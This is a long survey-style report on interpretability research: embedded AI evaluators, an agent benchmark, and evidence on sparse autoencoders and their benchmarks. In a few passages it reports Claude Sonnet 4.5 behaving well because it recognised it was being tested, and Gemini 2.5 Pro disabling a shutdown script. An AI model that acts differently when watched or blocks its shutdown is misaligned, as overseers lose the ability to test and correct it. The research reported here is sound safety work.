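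In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that information on the public's behalf.

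A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The terms differ in how much of the work the public will see.

| Assessor | People and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access; first assessment took eleven weeks | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
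| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |

The Apollo figures come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the Transluce terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis from METR's work at the company.

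These limits mattered a great deal in the first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

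METR's right to disclose the removals is valuable because readers then know that the published evidence is weaker than the evidence behind the conclusion. But they can't check the analysis or rerun it with other assumptions, which anyone can do with an experiment on an open model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, thinks repeatable tests matter as well as access. Donoho's frictionless reproducibility depends on shared data and code, and these arrangements usually provide neither.

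OpenAI's scheme has attracted more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow remits, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that colleagues point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

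*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's safeguard is that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings, including what the public can't see.

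Goodfire's role is the closest to the subject of the open platforms, since its researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs and find faults. Their main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic and reports that OpenAI's leaders had considered buying it. METR and Transluce, by contrast, take no payment from the companies they assess, though METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

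METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI total twelve people. Even with the other assessors, the group of outsiders who can examine the strongest models is tiny compared with the number of people who can download an open one. The companies also choose who gets access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, partly to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. So the open platforms have made it much easier to study models that were already available, but have done little to help people study closed models.

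### AI agents as a new kind of user

Most platforms are designed for people who read the documentation and write the code themselves. This is changing, and NNsight already has a guide for AI coding agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. If an agent can run an interpretability experiment from a one-line request, people who can't program could take part.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can find the feature that best represents a given concept. It used the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, each with 131,072 features. An agent receives the name of a concept, such as Portuguese text or job advertisements. It writes test sentences, sends up to 64 at a time to the model, and sees which features respond. It then revises the sentences, compares candidates and submits one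 feature. Each of the ten agents tried all 20 concepts three times.

The score compares the agent's choice with an "expert" feature from Neuronpedia and has three parts. The first is how prominent the feature is among all the features in the dictionary when the model reads text about the concept:

rank score = 100 × 2rₑ / (rₐ + rₑ)

Here rₑ is the average position of the expert feature and rₐ is that of the agent's feature. If the expert feature is on average the tenth most active and the agent's is the thirtieth, the agent scores 50. An agent that matches the expert feature scores 100.

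The activation score measures whether the feature responds more to the concept than to other texts, including deceptive ones such as an English paragraph about Portuguese. If *p* is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more strongly than one of the others, then

activation score = 100 × (2p − 1)

A feature that responds at random has a *p* of 0.5 and scores 0. For the third part, Tan and colleagues steer the model with the feature, and another language model rates from 0 to 4 how much the output concerns the concept. They subtract the higher of two ratings, one for unsteered output and one for output steered in a random direction, and convert the difference to a 100-point scale. Here are the results for four of the ten agents.

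| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents were nearly as good as the expert at finding a feature that responds to the right texts, but only about half as good at finding one that changes what the model writes. They sometimes designed a sensible experiment and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English sentence than to the Portuguese one. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, chose one that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed the response as negligible.

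At other times the agents were careful. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded to sentences about cats. The agent then tried phrases such as "copycat killer", which produced an even stronger response. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it and found the expert's feature instead. Doing more work didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 came first with an average of 39 test sentences and 32 candidate features per concept, while Claude Opus 5 used 78 sentences and 80 candidates for almost the same score.

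The steering gap probably exaggerates the agents' weakness. Their only tool measured how strongly features responded to text, so they couldn't try steering with a feature before submitting it. Some of the expert features came from Neuronpedia's ready-made steering examples, which somebody presumably picked because they steer well. No human researcher attempted the task under the same conditions, so the results don't show how well a graduate student would have done. The agents' scores also closely followed their general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.8, and developers have since released stronger models, so newer agents would probably do better.

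Agents can write the code, search a dictionary of 131,072 features and produce a plausible candidate, so for now they seem to reduce the technical skill a user needs. But someone still has to notice when the evidence contradicts the conclusion, and a newcomer is less likely to notice than an experienced researcher. A beginner who relied on GLM-5.2 would have received a confident report about the wrong feature.

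Cost may become more important as the agents improve. The experiments took little compute, because an agent needed only about 5 to 21 requests per concept, on a model that fits on a single graphics card. Running the agent is a separate expense, and even an established evaluator can benefit from help with it, as METR does from free access to Anthropic's models. A student could afford to have an agent investigate one concept, but if published work comes to depend on thousands of such investigations, laboratories with large budgets will have the same advantage they gained in computer vision once bigger networks began to perform better. Public services would also be under more load, because NDIF's 32 processors would have to handle requests from agents as well as people.

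## Has interpretability settled on too few methods and models?

If shared tools have locked interpretability into one method, it is most likely the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2024, a student studying the inside of a language model had good reason to choose SAEs, because Google DeepMind had already trained a set of them, and SAELens and Neuronpedia made them easy to use. Few other methods came with so much of the work already done.

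### How SAE papers became cheap

Using Gemma Scope takes far less computation than training it did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) first developed their study of its features, *Steering LLMs?*, on a machine with an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. For most of their datasets, the whole experiment runs within a day on one server.

Ready-made SAEs also influence which models people study. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of reading and controlling a model. They preferred models that already had SAEs, so that they would not have to train their own, and therefore used Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Gemma Scope also has SAEs for the 27-billion version, but they left that model out because nobody had published a list of what the features in those SAEs meant.

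*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mentions Neuronpedia's ready-made explanations as another practical advantage of SAEs. A researcher could learn much the same about an ordinary probe by running it over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages, but would have to set that up first. SAEs benefit from their earlier users, as technologies do in Arthur's adoption model.

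The most direct evidence of concentration would be a count of papers by method, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues counted papers by the model studied, so the evidence on methods is indirect. One sign of concentration is how many people redesigned the same tool, the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them between April and July 2024. When they used all eight for probing, the newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most designers had judged their SAEs by how well they rebuilt the activations with few active features, and improving on that measure apparently did little to make the features more useful.

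### The same few models

The survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues records the largest open-weight model in each paper. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%, although better open models were available for much of that time. The survey groups models by ability rather than by name, and most of its papers predate Gemma 2.

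Neuronpedia's catalogue gives some idea of which models people use now. Of its 40 models, 18 are versions of Gemma. GPT-2 Small is still listed, and its name appears in the titles of three of the site's 35 releases.

Studying a small or old model is reasonable if the findings also hold for other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when they do. Cognitive scientists have a similar problem, since they long drew conclusions about the human mind mainly from English speakers in rich Western countries. They can at least identify whom they left out, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

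It isn't obvious what it means for two models to contain the same component. Suppose researchers find an attention head that performs a certain function in one model and look for it in another. They might find a head that performs the same function at a different depth, or one that appears at the same point in training but connects to different parts of the network. Trott lists five such kinds of correspondence, and a finding may carry over to another model in some of these respects but not others.

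Trott tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions, trained on the same data from different random seeds. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. The depth at which the heads appeared varied much more. This was an easy case, because looking at the previous token is simple and useful to almost any language model. There is less reason to expect a finding about, say, how a small model represents deception to hold for a frontier model.

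### AxBench

From early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested steering and detection. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, with 500 for each of four locations across the two models.

In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent English (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

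score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the question.

The detection test measured how well each method distinguished texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. The score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

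| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA: fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1: one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
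| Trained probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did badly at steering, but so did almost every other method that alters activations. The exception was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed themselves. A trained probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than an SAE feature, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily control it.

When Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature using 144 labelled examples instead of relying on the feature's label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary often contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are partly to blame, since Neuronpedia's automatic explanations tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the test texts were also fairly easy to tell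 apart.

Unlike SAEs, the simpler methods need someone to name each concept and supply examples of it, but a language model wrote the examples for AxBench at less than a cent per concept.

### Probing with SAE features

Kantamneni and colleagues thought SAEs might help with probing when the data were poor. If a feature corresponds to a concept, a probe that uses only a few features should be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and made them harder by providing few training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, or testing on a different kind of text.

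A researcher who tries enough SAEs will eventually find one that beats the alternatives by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who picks whichever of five ordinary probing methods does best on practice data, then uses it on unseen test data. They checked whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the test results. With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or unevenly split between classes. When labels were wrong or the test text was unfamiliar, results on practice data would have been a poor guide, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe. Logistic regression did better on average.

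Automatic labelling of the kind Neuronpedia uses can mislead. It described one feature as mentions of living rooms, and the feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak comparison. In their own tests, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of tasks when both read just the last token of a text. This rose to 19.6% when they let the SAE probes use every token. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a good way to use every token, so reporting only the 19.6% figure would have made SAEs look much more useful than they were.

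### Spotting harmful requests

Google DeepMind had supplied the dictionaries for both of these studies, and in 2025 its own interpretability team tried them on a task directly relevant to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, even when the user disguised them with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to trick a model into complying. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous text contains. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others.

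An ordinary linear probe had a near-perfect detection score of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples well. About twenty features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

SAEs did help the team in a way that these scores don't reflect. When the team looked at which features best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that an SAE had prompted. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in other datasets, and then found that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

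In an online discussion of the results, Sam Marks, who had used SAEs in earlier research, objected to the team's conclusion. Marks thought that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a linear probe on this task, because nothing guarantees that a classifier works better on new data when it relies on only a few understandable concepts. Marks also pointed out that using a probe only to sort requests reveals nothing about how the model works, so a win for probes counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. Marks would rather see tests in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features the classifier may use.

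This is a fair point about what the experiment can establish, but the linear probe was still better at detecting harmful requests and took less compute.

### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had underrated SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's labels, so they made new ones from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran posts from eleven forums through Gemma 2 9B and recorded how often each feature was active in each post. A feature matched a tag well if it was active mainly on posts with that tag, and on most of those posts. They kept only features that also scored well on an existing measure of steering ability, then ran AxBench's steering test on up to fifty of the best matches from each forum.

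On several forums, the features now steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.59 on this model, but prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's original labels and got scores close to those in AxBench, which suggests that the improvement came from choosing and labelling features differently rather than from another change in the procedure.

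However, the comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen used AxBench's published LoRA scores and did not train LoRA on their new concepts. Those concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, but that alone would not explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed in the ratings for including the concept. The bigger limitation is that they chose the features first. Fifty well-matched features out of 131,000 show that some features steer well, but they don't help someone who needs to control a concept that isn't among them.

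Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering with features in products and call it "controlled damage" to the model. They see steering as useful evidence that a feature's label is right, because a feature that makes the model write about baseball probably has something to do with baseball.

The dispute also shows a risk of sharing one set of labels. Neuronpedia's explanations save researchers from writing their own, but when many of them are poor, they affect every study that relies on them, and researchers may blame the method instead. If each group had labelled its own features, the field would have wasted a lot of work, but the groups would have made different mistakes.

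The choice of model is a similar weakness. All four studies used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues also tested a smaller Gemma 2 model, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with another set of SAEs. The case against SAEs therefore depends heavily on one family of models and one laboratory's SAEs, and Trott's question applies to negative results as well as positive ones.

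### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They based this on several failures, including those in AxBench and the probing study, and said their own experiment alone would not have been enough. Two team members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the probing study, so much of the evidence against SAEs came from people at the company that had done most to make them available.

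In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, explaining that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team would now pick problems that matter for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for each problem, and try the simplest methods first. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and regretted measuring its progress by sparsity and reconstruction error, because it could not say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful.

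The team's main example comes from Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers edited its activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to present the new approach to other safety researchers.

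In the same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. Its technical paper lists Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy first, both of whom had worked on the negative results. Despite those results, the team still considered SAEs good for finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across features that indicate whether a model has information about a person or place. When they steered with these features, the model made up answers it would otherwise have refused to give, or refused simple questions it could answer.

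One might also expect a laboratory to behave this way in a field with some lock-in. Many outside researchers had built their work on the first Gemma Scope, so a second would be useful to them even if the laboratory had become less enthusiastic about the method.

### Neuronpedia's releases by method

Neuronpedia's home page gives a rough picture of what people have been sharing. The table groups the 35 releases listed there in October 2026 by main method. Neuronpedia does not group the releases this way or date them, so the years are estimates based on its blog, related papers and the order of the list.

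| Main method | 2024 or earlier | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 10 | 6 | 7 | 23 |
| Transcoders and circuit tracing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 11 | 10 | 14 | 35 |

SAEs made up ten of the first eleven releases and half of those in 2026. The number of new SAE releases hardly changed, so other methods joined SAEs rather than replacing them. A few releases could reasonably go in a different row or year. The table also counts Gemma Scope 2, which has thousands of SAEs, the same as a release with one. Because most of the site's tools work best with features, the table probably overstates how much of the field's work involves SAEs.

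One of the two "other" releases from 2025 is AxBench, which reports in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Neuronpedia lists AxBench among the two dozen SAE releases that this finding contradicts, so researchers who learned about SAEs from the site could also find the main evidence against them there.

The new methods of 2026 differ considerably from one another. Natural language autoencoders, which arrived in May, consist of two language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) explains that the first turns an activation into English and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have captured much of the information. But the text can contain false claims, and Lin and Chanin ask for help designing reliability tests that are hard to game.

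The attention-head viewer HeadVis followed in June and the Jacobian Lens in July, according to Neuronpedia's blog. HeadVis covered dozens of models from the start, probably because every transformer already has attention heads and displaying them requires no extra training. The natural language autoencoders started with only two models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, at one layer each. Anthropic had trained these autoencoders and released the code so that others could train more.

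SAEs and the newer method turned out to be useful to each other. Lin and Chanin fed SAE features into a natural language autoencoder and sometimes got sensible labels, more cheaply than by asking a leading language model. They say they don't know why this works. If it proves reliable, it could improve the labels at issue in the debate over AxBench.

### A quick exit, or the next laboratory's method?

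Interpretability arguably left a disappointing method quickly. The first SAEs for language models appeared in 2023, Gemma Scope followed in 2024, and by 2025 the team behind Gemma Scope had publicly lowered its expectations for SAEs. That is much faster than AI's move from rule-based systems to neural networks, or the crystallographers' change of file format.

Sharing helped the groups at Stanford and MIT test SAEs, because they could use ones Google DeepMind had released instead of training their own. The released SAEs made it easier to write papers using the method, but also papers showing that it didn't work very well. Switching to another method was easy too, because a researcher can train a linear probe on the same activations as an SAE, often with the same software.

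A less flattering reading is that the field follows whichever method a large laboratory has just released. Anthropic did much to popularise SAEs in 2023. Of the six Neuronpedia releases in 2026 that used neither SAEs nor circuit tracing, four came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, one from OpenAI and one from the MIT Media Lab. Individual researchers contributed six of the year's seven SAE releases. Outside researchers seem to have been extending SAEs to new models while the laboratories introduced newer methods.

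The two readings are compatible, since a field can abandon methods quickly and still depend on a few companies for new ones. On methods, the evidence favours the first reading. SAEs kept many users after 2025, but the alternatives grew and took different directions, which is not what Arthur's model predicts for a technology with a large lead. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes six separate orientations in the field, including complete reverse-engineering, studying how models develop during training, and getting models to explain themselves. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) had already listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research programme. There is much weaker evidence that researchers have spread out across models, or that outsiders now decide what the next widely shared method will be.

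The pragmatic approach could also narrow the field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and that a method which has to beat less resource-intensive approaches on a practical task may pass that test without producing any understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, which may invent the thoughts they are supposed to reveal. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

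Neural networks would have failed such a test for much of the 1990s. Google DeepMind's team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time, and doesn't ask everyone to stop. But it wants its own research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives within two to five. A researcher who expects more time has more reason to keep working on a method that currently performs worse than the alternatives.

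Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field has the opposite problem. They think researchers can still publish a new method without showing that anyone could use it, while reviewers may dismiss practical applications as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop devoted to making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being useful enough. If that is typical, few researchers have yet felt much pressure to meet the pragmatic standard.

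### Does interpretability take effort from other safety research?

Easy tools could also narrow AI safety as a whole. A student who might have worked on behavioural tests or security may choose interpretability because Neuronpedia makes it easy to start. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list this opportunity cost among the risks of interpretability, along with false confidence, misuse and failures in deployment. They conclude that interpretability should be one approach among many.

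Google DeepMind's team describes a case where a simpler approach was enough. The team told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it could finish a series of maths problems. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the team explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Studying the model's internals would have taken much more work and might have added little.

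Marks concludes more broadly from such cases that interpretability is less necessary than people thought whenever a method that ignores a model's internals does as well as one that studies them. Another researcher in the same discussion said they had largely moved from mechanistic interpretability to evaluations and other work on model internals.

In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, work on internals supported behavioural testing, so counting the two as rivals would exaggerate the opportunity cost. The behavioural tests had stopped working because the model recognised them as tests, and researchers who knew how to alter activations partly repaired them. Google DeepMind's team argues that better test data would not have solved the problem for long, because it is hard to make a test realistic enough to fool a capable model.

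None of this shows how many people interpretability has drawn away from other safety research, or what they would have done otherwise. Some of them might have left the field, and Google might have used the computing power for Gemma Scope on something unrelated to safety. A student who simply wants an easy start could also choose behavioural testing, which has a convenient tool in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Research that has no such platform is the most likely to lose out, including research on models that only their developers can examine.

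## Are the shared interpretability benchmarks reliable?

CASP's assessors can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one. Interpretability researchers have no such reference, because nobody knows which features a language model uses. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a feature that seems to stand for sarcasm, nobody can look up whether the model uses such a feature. Benchmarks therefore rely on proxy tasks that a good dictionary of features should do well on.

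Researchers usually used to judge how interpretable a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was by how accurately it reconstructed activations with few active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature and still explain nothing. Training for few active features can also damage the features. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for "short". Both would be active on "short", so training favours switching the first one off there. The first feature then seems to cover words starting with S but misses an arbitrary few per cent of them, a problem called *feature absorption*.

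*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* suggests building a reference dictionary by hand for one task and comparing the sparse autoencoder with it. This works only if someone already knows which concepts the task involves.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench scores each SAE in eight ways.

| Measure | What a good SAE should make possible |
|---|---|
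| Reconstruction | The model predicts text almost as well when the SAE's version replaces its own activation |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | One feature, or a few, can detect a given concept |
| Feature absorption | A feature has no arbitrary gaps |
| RAVEL | An edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still expects Parisians to speak French |
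| Unlearning | The model loses dangerous biological knowledge and keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deleting a few features removes a classifier's bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deleting the features for one category harms the detection of that category only |

For SCR, the tester trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The tester then deletes the features most associated with gender and tries the classifier on balanced texts:

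SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced texts gets 90%, the score is 15 / 30, or 0.5.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka design came first or nearly first on five of the eight measures, including SCR and TPP. It was slightly worse at reconstruction, so a ranking based on reconstruction alone would have placed it lower.

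### Chanin's audit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of SAEBench's tests. One of them, *sae-probes*, was added later and uses 113 tasks from the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The ordinary sparse-probing test uses five datasets.

Chanin helped write SAEBench and works at Decode Research, which maintains SAELens and Neuronpedia and employed three of SAEBench's five lead authors. Most of his findings reflect badly on the benchmark, which makes them easier to believe. But he assumes in the audit that better SAEs are worth building, and someone with no stake in SAEs might have questioned that too.

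Chanin first ran every test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as which texts to use. Any difference between runs was therefore noise.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest gap to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
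| SCR, ten features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, fifty features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher has run the test once on each of two SAEs. Suppose SAE A scores 0.800 on sae-probes and SAE B scores 0.805. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.002, so the difference between them has one of √2 × 0.002, or about 0.0028. Chanin estimated the 0.002 from only five runs, so the usual 95% standard requires a gap of 2.78 times that:

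2.78 × 0.0028 ≈ 0.008

B's lead of 0.005 is too small to show that B is better. If the researcher averaged three runs of the test for each SAE, the smallest trustworthy gap would drop below 0.005, and the same lead would be large enough. On TPP, the smallest trustworthy gap is almost as large as the score itself.

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. A sound score should generally rise as an SAE learns. At SCR's usual setting of ten deleted features, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs, while TPP rose slightly. With fifty or more features deleted, TPP fell for all four SAEs. With 500 deleted, both scores fell.

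Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these, so Chanin ran a harder test. He trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested portions they used at each training step, with three seeds per version. Counting every setting separately, the tests produced 34 scores. The version accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of them, a level that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic checks such as reconstruction error, which SAEBench was supposed to improve on. The others were sae-probes with one and with five features, and one part of RAVEL.

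The four versions may really be about equally good at what the other 27 scores measure. But a researcher who trained each version once and picked the one with the best SCR score would have chosen a different version with each of the three seeds.

### Data with known features

To find out whether the scores track quality, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate. *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, supplies artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a poodle only if it is a dog. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations without showing them the true features, then measured how closely the features each SAE learned matched the true ones. Each SAE had room for only 4,096 features, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly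 the 4,096 most common ones.

He then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with the true ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 at the setting Chanin treated as standard. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten features deleted but −0.64 with 500, so at that setting better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also assembled a perfect dictionary from the true features. Even with ten deletions, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

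Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. That removes part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had done well on both. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already reported a warning sign about TPP in the online post that introduced *SAEBench*. They compared SAEs for a normal language model with SAEs for one with random weights, and the SAEs for the normal model generally scored much higher on every measure except TPP. They cautioned that TPP scores might not be comparable across models, which was a reasonable explanation at the time.

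The features in the synthetic data are straight directions, which real features may not be. Chanin also could not use the data for RAVEL or automated interpretability, which need real language. The best test, sae-probes, depends only on when features are active, so it cannot detect whether their directions are wrong. In another check, Chanin shuffled the directions in a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but added the wrong direction to the activation. The shuffled SAE would be useless for steering a model, yet its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

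### SAEs with random parts

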